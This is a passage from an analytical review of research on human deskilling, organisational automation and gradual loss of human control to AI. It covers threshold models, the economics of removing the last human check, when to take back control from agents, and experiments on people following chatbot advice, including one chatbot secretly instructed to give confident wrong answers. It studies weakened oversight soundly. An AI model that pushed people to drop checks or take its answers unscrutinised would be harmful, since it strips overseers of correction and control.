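Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at K ≈ 0.85, where the curve is steepest. At that point, an increase of 0.01 in AI capability lowers human capability by about 0.12. When they varied the other parameters, the steepest point stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. They call the result a paradox, after an effect in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

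A steepest point is weak evidence of a threshold, because every S-curve has one, however gradual. In the equations, stability changes only at K = 1. Below that, a fully capable society is stable, because the few people who try the AI find that it does worse than they do and drop it. Full dependence is stable at every K. Both outcomes are therefore stable at K = 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, so 0.85 is not a threshold in the equations.

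According to Park and colleagues, random variation pushes people over the basin boundary before K reaches 1. That may contribute, but the starting point alone could explain most of the fall. When the printed equations are solved without randomness at the supplement's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ and δ = 0.5), a society that starts from H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 ends up dependent once K exceeds about 0.75. A society that starts from H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 stays close to full capability at K = 0.90, where the simulated society fell to 0.162. The threshold therefore depends on the AI and also, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, on how capable and reliant people were at the start.

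The value of 0.75 need not match the published 0.85, because the simulation also has a "scope" of 0.7, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, but the printed equations have no such term. Park and colleagues use scope to explain why calculators did no great harm: they are better than people at arithmetic, but arithmetic is under 1% of what people do with their minds. For arithmetic alone, the printed equations predict complete dependence, which may be roughly right and doesn't seem to have mattered much.

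The figures do not seem very stable either. For what appears to be the same scenario (K = 0.90, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time), the main text gives a final capability of 0.16 and the supplement about 0.35.

The strongest objection to both models is that people who delegate one skill may put the time into another. Park and colleagues test this by modeling two skills that share a limited amount of time. If AI is good at only one, and people put all the time they save into the other, total capability ends slightly higher than it began. If AI is good at both, both skills collapse. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether people can keep finding skills that AI lacks, and two skills are too few to model that.

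### Whether lost skill comes back

The paper claims that a society which delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. In support, the supplement estimates that, at the baseline rates and with all AI removed, capability would take about 2,000 steps to rise from zero to half its full level.

With D = 0, the equation reduces to dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and H takes about 92 steps to rise from 0 to 0.5, not 2,000. A sensitivity analysis in the main text also contradicts the 2,000, giving a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε. Relearning is very slow at first but speeds up once there is some skill to build on. Under full delegation, H takes about 96 steps to fall from 0.8 to the 0.045 in the table. So in this model, people who stop using AI regain their skill in about the time it took to lose it.

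Reliance keeps them in the dependent state. An unskilled person sees that the AI is better than she is and never starts the 92 steps. Making the AI somewhat worse doesn't help, since even a poor AI is better than someone with no skill. An institution could break this form of hysteresis by requiring practice, but breaking it would be much harder if the skill could not return.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models skill erosion and relearning with separate speeds. A population of experts adopts AI once a benefit parameter exceeds 1, however fast skills erode. The threshold for returning to unaided work depends only on how quickly people relearn, and is 0.32 at one relearning speed and 0.49 at twice that speed. The speed of erosion affects other outcomes, such as how long a temporary advantage of AI must last before it locks a population in. If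 the model is right, a profession that wants to be able to return to unaided work should find out how long it takes to retrain someone, which is easier to measure than how fast practising members are losing skill.

### Fits that leave out the loop

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β from four sets of results, on school pupils, doctors performing colonoscopies, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. Each estimate applies the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/t to a single decline over a single period. For example, the doctors' detection rate fell by 21% in 12 weeks, which gives 0.020 per week. Any decline would give some value of β, so the curve was certain to fit. They acknowledge that these estimates have no degrees of freedom, and argue that the value lies in using the same equations for all four. But the formula uses only the forgetting part of those equations. The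 25-fold range they report for β also mixes rates per session, per week and per month.

The assumption that unused skills fade has better support. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which presents another model with two stable outcomes and a collapse threshold, compares its forgetting term with a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies, in which cognitive skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones. This supports one step in the feedback loop, but even if every step were well supported, their combined effect could still be too weak to produce a tipping point.

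For their main test, Park and colleagues use PISA, the OECD's mathematics, reading and science tests for 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They fit the equation for H to 102 scores from 15 countries with three shared parameters, and it accounts for 94.6% of the variation. Their model scores 521 on BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, compared with 541 for a separate straight line for each country (lower is better).

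The comparison may be less favourable than it looks. Three shared parameters can't account for the difference between Finland's and Indonesia's scores in 2003, so each country's starting score presumably comes from the data. If those 15 starting values count as parameters, the BIC rises to about 590, and the straight lines have the lower BIC.

A more basic problem is that the fit measures delegation by the share of people with internet access in each country, which ranges from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022. Nearly all of that period came before pupils had AI that could do their homework, and people can have internet access without handing over tasks. The fit also treats these figures as fixed inputs, whereas in the model people choose how much to delegate. This removes the second equation, the only one that contains K. Even a perfect fit to the school scores would therefore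 provide no evidence about a threshold in AI capability or about the loop.

The decline has other possible causes. The OECD says that no single factor explains it and that it began before the pandemic in many countries, according to *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?*, a report on the 2025 round by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Park and colleagues concede that their data can't establish causality, but argue that a rival cause would have to follow internet access across 15 countries. That is a fair point, though smartphones and less reading for pleasure might well do so.

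The 2025 PISA scores, which the OECD released in September 2026, allow a first test of the model on data that were not used to build it. NDTV's *PISA 2025* reports that the average mathematics score was 22 points lower than in 2015, but that the science score barely changed between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots reached schools. An explanation based on a general loss of skill through delegation would have to account for the steady science score.

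### Reading K off an exam

Park and colleagues estimate where society stands relative to the threshold by dividing an AI model's score by an expert's on four tests: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, short programming problems, the American medical licensing exam and the bar exam for lawyers. The average is 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold with GPT-4. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, just below the threshold, but every later model on their list is well above it.

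The implication is even stronger in medicine, where GPT-4 already scored 1.00 relative to experts on the licensing exam. At K = 1 the independent outcome disappears, so the equations, taken literally, mean that complete dependence has been the only stable outcome for doctors since early 2023. Exam scores more likely overstate how much of a doctor's work AI can take over, and the paper treats them as upper bounds. But then the real K is unknown, and a threshold of 0.85 can't serve as a warning.

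The model also does not predict dates, because the length of a step depends on which forgetting rate is used. If the model's rate of 0.03 per step represents the rate estimated from the colonoscopy results, a step lasts about ten days and the 200 steps of the simulation cover nearly six years. If it represents the pilots' rate, a step lasts 15 months and the simulation covers 250 years. Almost any record of human skill since 2023 is compatible with one of these timescales. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from a model, and that the evidence so far concerns decay rates, not bistability.

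### What would confirm or refute the models

Huang and Vishnoi have no real data, but they describe how to collect some. Researchers would follow people through many similar tasks, recording what share people delegate, how well they do alone and how well the AI does alone. The researchers would have to pick some tasks at random for people to do without AI, because people who choose which tasks to keep may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are.

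They illustrate the method with invented figures. Over four periods of 50 tasks, a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% and her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The AI's skill is 0.8. From these figures they estimate Δ ≈ 2.4 and κ ≈ 4.6, which puts the tipping share for someone of her skill below 10%, so the method classifies her as heading for dependence. But a learner who got a little worse each period, with no tipping point, could produce the same figures.

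Telling the two apart requires at least two groups. Researchers could give people of equal skill the same AI, require one group to delegate a little and the other a lot for some weeks, and then let everyone choose how much to delegate. If the groups keep moving apart once they can choose, there are two basins. If they converge, there is one outcome, and the loop is too weak to matter. Giving some people a better AI would test the other main prediction, that the tipping share falls as AI improves. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their mechanism would be in doubt if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled.

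Testing the threshold claim of Park and colleagues would require measuring the unaided skill of many comparable groups working with AI of different capability. The claim would gain support if skill dropped sharply at about the same K in each group. If the drop instead came at different values of K, depending on how skilled and reliant each group was at the start, the results would support the equations but refute the idea of one critical capability. Their simulation also predicts that people keep more skill where the AI often fails. At K = 0.90, people's final capability rises from 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI to 0.346 with one that is unavailable a quarter of the time. Comparing hospitals that have frequent outages with those that don't would be a natural way to test this prediction.

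They also propose to look for people who fail to recover after losing access to AI, although their own equation implies that such people should recover. A better test would swap a strong AI for a weaker one and let people choose whether to use it. If they return to doing the work themselves, there is no hysteresis at that level of skill. If many people delegate a steady 30% or 40% of their work for years and keep their unaided skill, neither set of equations describes them.

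## Organisations under cost and competitive pressure

In the models of skill loss, the doctor decides for herself how many scans to pass to the software, but in most workplaces an employer makes that choice and considers cost as well as the error rate. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model an employer that cares only about cost and risk. Under their basic assumptions, this employer gives each task entirely to a person or entirely to an AI system.

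### The cheaper worker gets the whole task

In the model, C is the cost of having a person do the task, and R is the risk that comes with her, such as mistakes, absence or resignation. The AI system has a cost C′ and a risk R′, which adds together its unreliability, the legal exposure it creates and the damage its failures would do to the organisation's reputation. A factor λ converts risk into money and is higher for a more cautious organisation. The AI system gets the task if

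C′ + λR′ < C + λR.

The employer has no reason to split the task between the person and the AI system, because each 1% moved to the AI system saves the same amount of money. Moving the whole task therefore saves a hundred times as much as moving 1% of it.

Suppose a person can schedule a hospital's scans for 100 a day and software would cost 150, with risk included in both figures. The cost of the software falls by 10% a year. It is 135 after one year, 121.5 after two and 109 after three, and the hospital changes nothing. After four years it is 98.4, and the hospital moves all the scheduling to the software, even though that year's fall in cost was the smallest of the four.

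This hospital, like the one that always buys the cheaper reading of a scan, would switch back if people became cheaper than AI again. Banerjee and Singh derive what they call the irreversibility of automation, but they assume that AI never gets more expensive, that human costs and outside constraints stay the same, and that switching costs almost nothing. Under those conditions the hospital could switch back but never has a reason to.

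### A thousand small jumps

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 tasks, and the costs of having people do them follow a bell curve around 100. AI costs the same for every task and gets cheaper as before. The table compares a hospital where human costs vary a lot (two-thirds of tasks cost between 80 and 120) with one where they are nearly the same (two-thirds cost between 95 and 105).

| Years | AI cost | Tasks handed over, varied hospital | Tasks handed over, uniform hospital |
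|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 135 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 121.5 | 141 | 0 |
| 3 | 109.4 | 320 | 31 |
| 4 | 98.4 | 532 | 624 |
| 5 | 88.6 | 716 | 989 |
| 6 | 79.7 | 845 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 64.6 | 962 | 1,000 |

In the varied hospital, the total number of tasks transferred to AI follows an S-curve, although each task switches overnight. In the uniform hospital, nearly 600 tasks switch in the fourth year.

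Banerjee and Singh conclude that workforces change in discrete jumps, and they predict that whole industries will go from almost no adoption to rapid diffusion instead of following a smooth S-curve. The rule alone doesn't imply this prediction about industries. In the varied hospital, each jump is one task in a thousand, which nobody outside would notice. The prediction needs either tasks with very similar costs or an event that changes the cost of many tasks together.

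Liability could supply such an event. Banerjee and Singh treat it as part of the AI system's risk, because nobody can punish software for causing harm, so the organisation bears the liability. Suppose this adds 40 to the cost of AI on every task. Scan scheduling then moves to AI after nine years instead of four, and AI has only 162 tasks in the varied hospital after six years. If a regulator then certifies the software and the extra 40 disappears, the number rises to 845 at once. Banerjee and Singh expect such spikes when, for example, American regulators clear a diagnostic tool. Liability therefore delays the handover of many decisions, which can then all move together when the law changes.

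The cost of developing AI can create a tipping point. In the model, part of the price is a one-off development cost divided by the number of deployments, so the price falls as more users join. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one task, with human costs that vary as in the first hospital. The software costs 60 per hospital to run, and its users share a development bill of 20,000. With 400 users the price is 110, at which only 309 hospitals want the software, so use shrinks. With 600 users the price is 93, at which 631 want it, so use grows until it settles at about 745. The critical mass is 500 users. Banerjee and Singh predict cascades like this but do not work through such a case. A vendor with enough money could start a cascade by selling at a loss until the 500th hospital signs.

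AI could also become good at many tasks at once, which would make even a varied hospital switch abruptly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such jumps in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, and much more evidence of steady improvement across tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

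The evaluations measure capability, the horizontal axis of the graph, and don't record whether any employer handed the work over to AI. In the uniform hospital, the price of AI also changes smoothly, but the hospital still hands over most of the tasks in a single year.

### When it pays to share a task

Banerjee and Singh note that the sharp switch in their result depends on costs rising linearly and on the employer being free to choose any mix of people and AI. If costs are nonlinear, tasks interact or outside constraints apply, the cheapest arrangement may be a mix that shifts gradually.

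Costs may curve because the software's work needs checking. Suppose the software takes the easy scheduling first and needs more supervision as the cases get harder, so that giving it a share q of the work adds 30q² to the total cost. The hospital then hands over work until the next portion would cost the same whether people or the software did it, which happens at q = (100 − C′)/60, where C′ includes risk as before. At the same falling price, the software does 3% of the scheduling after four years, 34% after six, 70% after nine and all of it only after 13.

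Constraints also lead organisations to split work between people and AI. If the law requires people to do at least 20% of a hospital's work and AI could do all of it for less, a hospital that minimises costs will assign exactly 20% to people. From outside, it looks the same as a hospital that keeps 20% for people because the hard cases need them. If the rule is repealed, only the first hospital will hand the rest to AI, and it will do so immediately.

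Banerjee and Singh also use the model to show that middle managers can be the most exposed to replacement by AI. Replacing people saves most at the top of an organisation, where salaries are highest, but the legal and reputational risks are also greatest there. Middle managers are the most exposed if the risks fall faster than the savings just below the top, and the savings fall faster than the risks further down. Because middle managers approve a lot of other people's work, replacing them would transfer decision authority along with labour.

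### The last human step

Employers care about speed as well as cost, and speed gives them a different reason to hand the last few decisions to AI systems. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. For example, a process might have ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI system 0.01 hours.

| Steps done by AI | Total hours | Speed-up |
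|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.01 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100 |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, applies this to companies that use AI agents to develop AI, where people have so far given up less of the decision-making than of any other function. They argue that each further step yields a bigger speed-up than the one before, so companies lose more and more by holding back, especially when they expect an early lead to become permanent. If they are right, a gradual transfer could end abruptly. A company might take years over the first nine steps and then hand over the tenth in a hurry, because that step alone multiplies its speed by eleven.

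The value of the speed-up depends on how much more work the organisation could use. In every row of the table, automating a step saves the same 0.99 hours. A clinic with forty patients a week gains no more from automating the tenth step than the first, because it has no more patients to treat. A laboratory that could use a hundred times as many experiments gains a great deal from the speed-up.

Some steps also take the same time whether a person or an AI system is in charge of them. If the process includes a cell culture that needs ten hours to grow, handing over the last human step raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 times to just under 2 times. Even if the fixed step takes only one hour, handing over the last human step less than doubles the speed, compared with an elevenfold gain when there is no fixed step.

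The cost of errors deters organisations from removing human checks less than one might expect. Suppose the last human step in a process is a check that catches a serious error in 1% of runs, and that software doing the same check would miss all of them. In 109 hours the process completes 100 runs with the human check, or 1,090 without it, of which about 11 contain a serious error. Removing the human check is then more profitable unless an error costs more than about 91 times what a run earns. Errors would be costly enough to justify keeping the check in surgery, but perhaps not in advertising.

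Liability may keep a person in the process without preserving much of her control. If the law requires a human signature, the company can cut her review from an hour to a minute, which gives a speed-up of 94. Or it can have her review only some of the runs. The speed-up is 17 if she reviews half of them, 50 if she reviews one in ten and 91 if she reviews one in a hundred. The speed-up therefore jumps from 9.2 to 100 only if the company has to remove the last step all at once, and in practice it can reduce that step gradually. The bottleneck argument gives a good reason to expect human review to become less thorough or less frequent, but a much weaker reason to expect a day on which people formally give up the decision, because they might have little control over it by then.

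### Taking control back

An employer that has handed a task to an AI system may want to take it back when things go wrong. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that alternates between being directed by a person, who uses AI and checks its work, and being run by an AI system alone. In the model, the person costs more than the AI system but is more reliable.

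Incidents in the model form a Hawkes process, so each one temporarily raises the rate of further ones. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test edits the wrong file, and the confusing result leads it to misread the next test. If fresh incidents occur once a day and every incident causes another 0.5 on average, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two a day. If every incident causes another 0.9, the total is ten a day. Yan and colleagues assume that checking makes incidents less likely to cause others. If checking halves that average from 0.9 to 0.45, the total falls from ten a day to about 1.8, so a person's attention is most useful when incidents tend to cause more incidents.

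There is some evidence that past incidents help predict later ones. Yan and colleagues fitted models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Models with a memory of past incidents predicted later ones better than otherwise similar models without it. The same was true in 950 runs of a separate set of agent tasks. Yan and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and the incident labels are provisional.

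The fee for each handover produces hysteresis, meaning that the manager's choice depends partly on who is already in charge. Suppose a person runs the project for 10 a day, while AI costs 4 a day plus 2 for every incident. If switching were free, the manager would hand over whenever there were fewer than three incidents a day and take back control whenever there were more. If each switch costs 20 and she expects conditions to last ten days, a switch must save more than 2 a day to be worthwhile. She therefore hands over when there are fewer than two incidents a day and takes back control when there are more than four. Between those rates, she leaves control where it is.

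The gap can widen over time. If the staff who used to run the project have left or lost their skills, taking it back might cost 60 instead of 20. The manager then puts up with six incidents a day before she takes the project back, although the point at which she would hand it over has not changed.

Yan and colleagues replace these fixed points with rates. Their controller sets one rate for taking over and another for handing back, so a switch becomes more likely as incidents accumulate but may come early or late. They don't intend this as an emergency stop, which would have to act immediately. When they raised the fee, the controller switched less often and kept each project in its starting mode for longer. Projects that began under AI therefore spent a smaller share of their time under human control, while those that began under a person spent a larger share.

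The controller learned by trial and error in a simulation, where it did better than leaving either people or AI permanently in charge. In projects that started under AI, people were in control for 0.9% of the time when the knock-on effect was half its baseline strength, 46% at the baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline. The share rose steeply, but three settings are too few to show whether it jumps at a threshold or follows an S-curve. The effects of checking and the costs of switching are also assumptions, and no one has yet measured them in a working organisation.

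### Institutions that stop needing people

Taking back control from AI systems could in principle become too difficult for anyone to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this might happen to a whole society without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system trying to seize power.

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work in them, and that need keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is steering them. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

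Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Competition pushes companies to make this shift to AI, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Expectations can speed it up, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will take, which leaves fewer people able to do them.

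States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil, which can give less attention to its citizens. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and this check disappears if machines do their work.

Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, an idea could spread even while it harms everyone who believes it.

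Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more. Voters who want the state to protect their jobs must appeal to a government that no longer relies on their taxes. The remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can go on buying things, but they now rely on a state that doesn't need them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, it gains power over what citizens read about the government.

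### Whether there is a point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they don't identify a threshold at which it becomes so. Mutual reinforcement alone doesn't create such a threshold. Suppose each unit of influence that people lose over the economy leads, through the state and culture, to a further loss of g units. The total loss stays finite while g is below 1, but once g reaches 1, the losses continue without any further push until no influence remains.

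In the gradual scenario, a tipping point would therefore occur when g passes 1. The value of g might rise as human labour matters less, because each loss then meets less resistance, and a society could drift for decades before reaching that point. But Kulveit and colleagues rely on verbal reasoning and historical examples, and nobody has estimated g. They make a tipping point plausible but don't show that one exists. Even after that point, a large enough effort from outside the loop might still reverse the losses, if anyone could mount one.

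One of their illustrations, a simplified model inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, does contain an abrupt change. The share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the share reaches zero. While wages were rising, anyone who judged the position of workers by their pay would have concluded that automation was good for them.

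*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. On this account, the timing of the collapse depends as much on the critical event as on the earlier weakening. A badly weakened society could therefore look healthy because no such event has happened yet.

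### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these gradual scenarios are mostly passive. He argues that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and resist. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rural workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent strikes by American screenwriters over AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

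Kulveit and colleagues consider some of the feedback that could restrain the shift to AI. They discuss the hope that the economy, the state and culture will keep one another in check, but reply that influence between them can run in either direction and that the same incentives push all three towards AI. They also argue that AI could help states predict and suppress unrest. Their reply is incomplete because showing that a check can fail does not show that it will.

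The historical cases don't settle the question in Jedlička's favour either. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. If both sides are right, people will probably resist, but resistance has the best chance of success early, when the losses are still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

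Resistance also depends on people noticing a problem. In Yan and colleagues' model, incidents prompt people to take back control, which is the kind of restraining feedback Jedlička has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that can continue while every AI system does what its owner asked. A hospital manager who intervenes only after seeing errors would then have no reason to intervene.

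Jedlička's objection about geography seems stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, but he points out that the United States, the European Union and China have very different laws and institutions, and that AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. A region that kept people working in its factories and ministries would retain the skills to run them and show other regions that this could be done. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a region falls behind its rivals. How far it falls behind depends on how much of its work resembles that of the clinic with forty patients and how much resembles that of the laboratory.

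Jedlička also argues that the most abrupt change might come from people. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI to arrive. Similarly, a bank can fail, whatever the state of its accounts, if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He offers the idea as a concept, with no model or estimate of when it might occur. If this is possible, a large shift in who decides, towards AI or away from it, could happen while AI capability hardly changes, and nobody could predict it from a graph that plots the shift against capability.

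## Experiments with people and with groups of AI agents

Whether people would lose control to AI systems depends partly on how they respond when they can let an AI system decide for them. In the models in the earlier sections, people are assumed to delegate more as AI improves, delegate less when it fails, and copy one another. Experiments can test these assumptions one at a time, although on a much smaller scale than a hospital or a profession.

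### Following a wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind. Some participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a confident explanation.

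In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people could consult a chatbot, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. They opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

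The 79.8% probably overstates how much thinking people gave up, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People opened the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles, and it could mislead them only on those, so accuracy on those puzzles must have fallen by about 27 percentage points, which is still large.

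The chatbot also made people more confident. People with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though half of its answers were wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the result as evidence for a third mode of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. A simpler explanation would also fit the result. People may have assumed that a popular chatbot could solve a short puzzle, which is usually a reasonable assumption outside the laboratory.

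In another experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more distrustful of the chatbot. But they still followed wrong advice more than half of the time, despite the feedback. Because they received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which helped.

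Time pressure had less effect on reliance than one might expect, given that Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% when they had as long as they liked. (Typing a question also takes time, so a chatbot may not be much of a shortcut under a deadline.)

The chatbot was correct about half the time in all of these experiments, so the results can't show whether people would hand over more decisions to a more accurate one, gradually or abruptly.

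### When people could decline to answer

Unlike the puzzles, the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gave people a respectable way to say that they didn't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose an AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong, because they wanted one that nobody had good reason to follow. Some stronger models usually got them right.

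People without AI declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while people who could ask the AI system declined 6% and 3%. In the next experiment, half of the 812 participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
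| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. The people in the last column were right 17% of the time and lost nearly 40 cents on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. But they put their confidence at 73.5, and answering is sensible for someone that confident. The AI system mainly distorted their estimate of how much they knew. People without AI also answered more often than their own confidence seemed to justify, so the AI system added to an existing tendency.

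Money had a clearer effect when a reminder of it appeared before each question. In that experiment, with 843 people, requests for AI advice fell from an average of 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. The share of questions that people declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI, and from 32% to 41% without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect on declining, but they found no sign that it did.

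In the last experiment, the AI system's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. With money at stake, they declined 7%, compared with 39% without AI.

The large step in these experiments is therefore between having no AI answer and having one, not between levels of AI capability, which stayed the same throughout. The experiments also don't rule out a gradual change between the two conditions. An AI system that answered only some of the questions, or that expressed uncertainty, might well have produced an intermediate result.

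Ten cents is also a very small stake. A doctor who signs a wrong recommendation may face a lawsuit, and researchers can't put a volunteer in that position. But she may also have to explain herself if she overrules software that her hospital has paid for, so real responsibility could make her more or less likely to accept its recommendations. Physical danger doesn't guarantee attention. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, though they may have trusted the people running the experiment as much as the car.

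### Whether reliance follows accuracy

Researchers have to vary an AI system's quality to find out whether people delegate to it in proportion to that quality. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents if it succeeded.

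A computer draws a random price, and a participant whose bid is at least that high pays the price and uses the tool. Her best bid is therefore what she thinks the attempt is worth. If she expects the tool to do as well for her as it did in the demonstration, that value is its success rate in the demonstration multiplied by 50 cents.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of an attempt | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
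| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell steadily, but by only six cents while the tool's value fell by twenty. People offered much less than a good tool was worth and nearly the full value of a bad one. They may have underbid for the good tool partly because they doubted their own ability to write instructions for it.

The averages show no apparent threshold. But every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment doesn't test whether the first error causes most of the drop in bids. If it does, that might explain why bids were so far below 45 cents even after a single error.

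Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested something closer to a real choice to delegate. Their 240 participants worked through ten items in each of three tasks, and for each item decided whether to answer it themselves or let the AI system answer for them. Afterwards they saw the right answer and the AI system's answer, and estimated how likely the AI system was to be right next time. The AI system was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures.

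People delegated more when they thought the AI system was more accurate, and less when they felt confident in themselves. Delegation rose gradually with believed accuracy. In the statistical model that Biswas and colleagues fitted, the odds of delegating are multiplied by about 5.5 as believed accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. Someone who delegates half the time when she believes the AI system is 50% accurate would delegate about 54% of the time if she believed it was 60% accurate, and only about 70% of the time if she believed it was 100% accurate.

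The average can change gradually even if each person switches abruptly. The pooled figures would look much the same if each participant switched to AI once they believed it had reached a certain accuracy, and that threshold varied from person to person. The hospitals' combined figures also changed gradually, although each hospital switched overnight.

The AI's accuracy in this experiment also differed only between tasks. Participants delegated more in travel planning and picture questions than in grammar, but they may have done so because they found those tasks harder or thought them better suited to AI. To show that people delegate more when the AI is better, an experiment would need to give different people better and worse AI for the same task.

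### What one visible error does

Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct revision of a belief after new evidence, and found that participants on average moved only about half as far as they should have. Suppose a participant believes that the AI system is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. If the next answer is wrong, she should lower her estimate to seven out of eleven, or about 64%, but with the average response she would lower it only to 67%. According to the same statistical model, her chance of delegating the next item would then fall by one to two percentage points.

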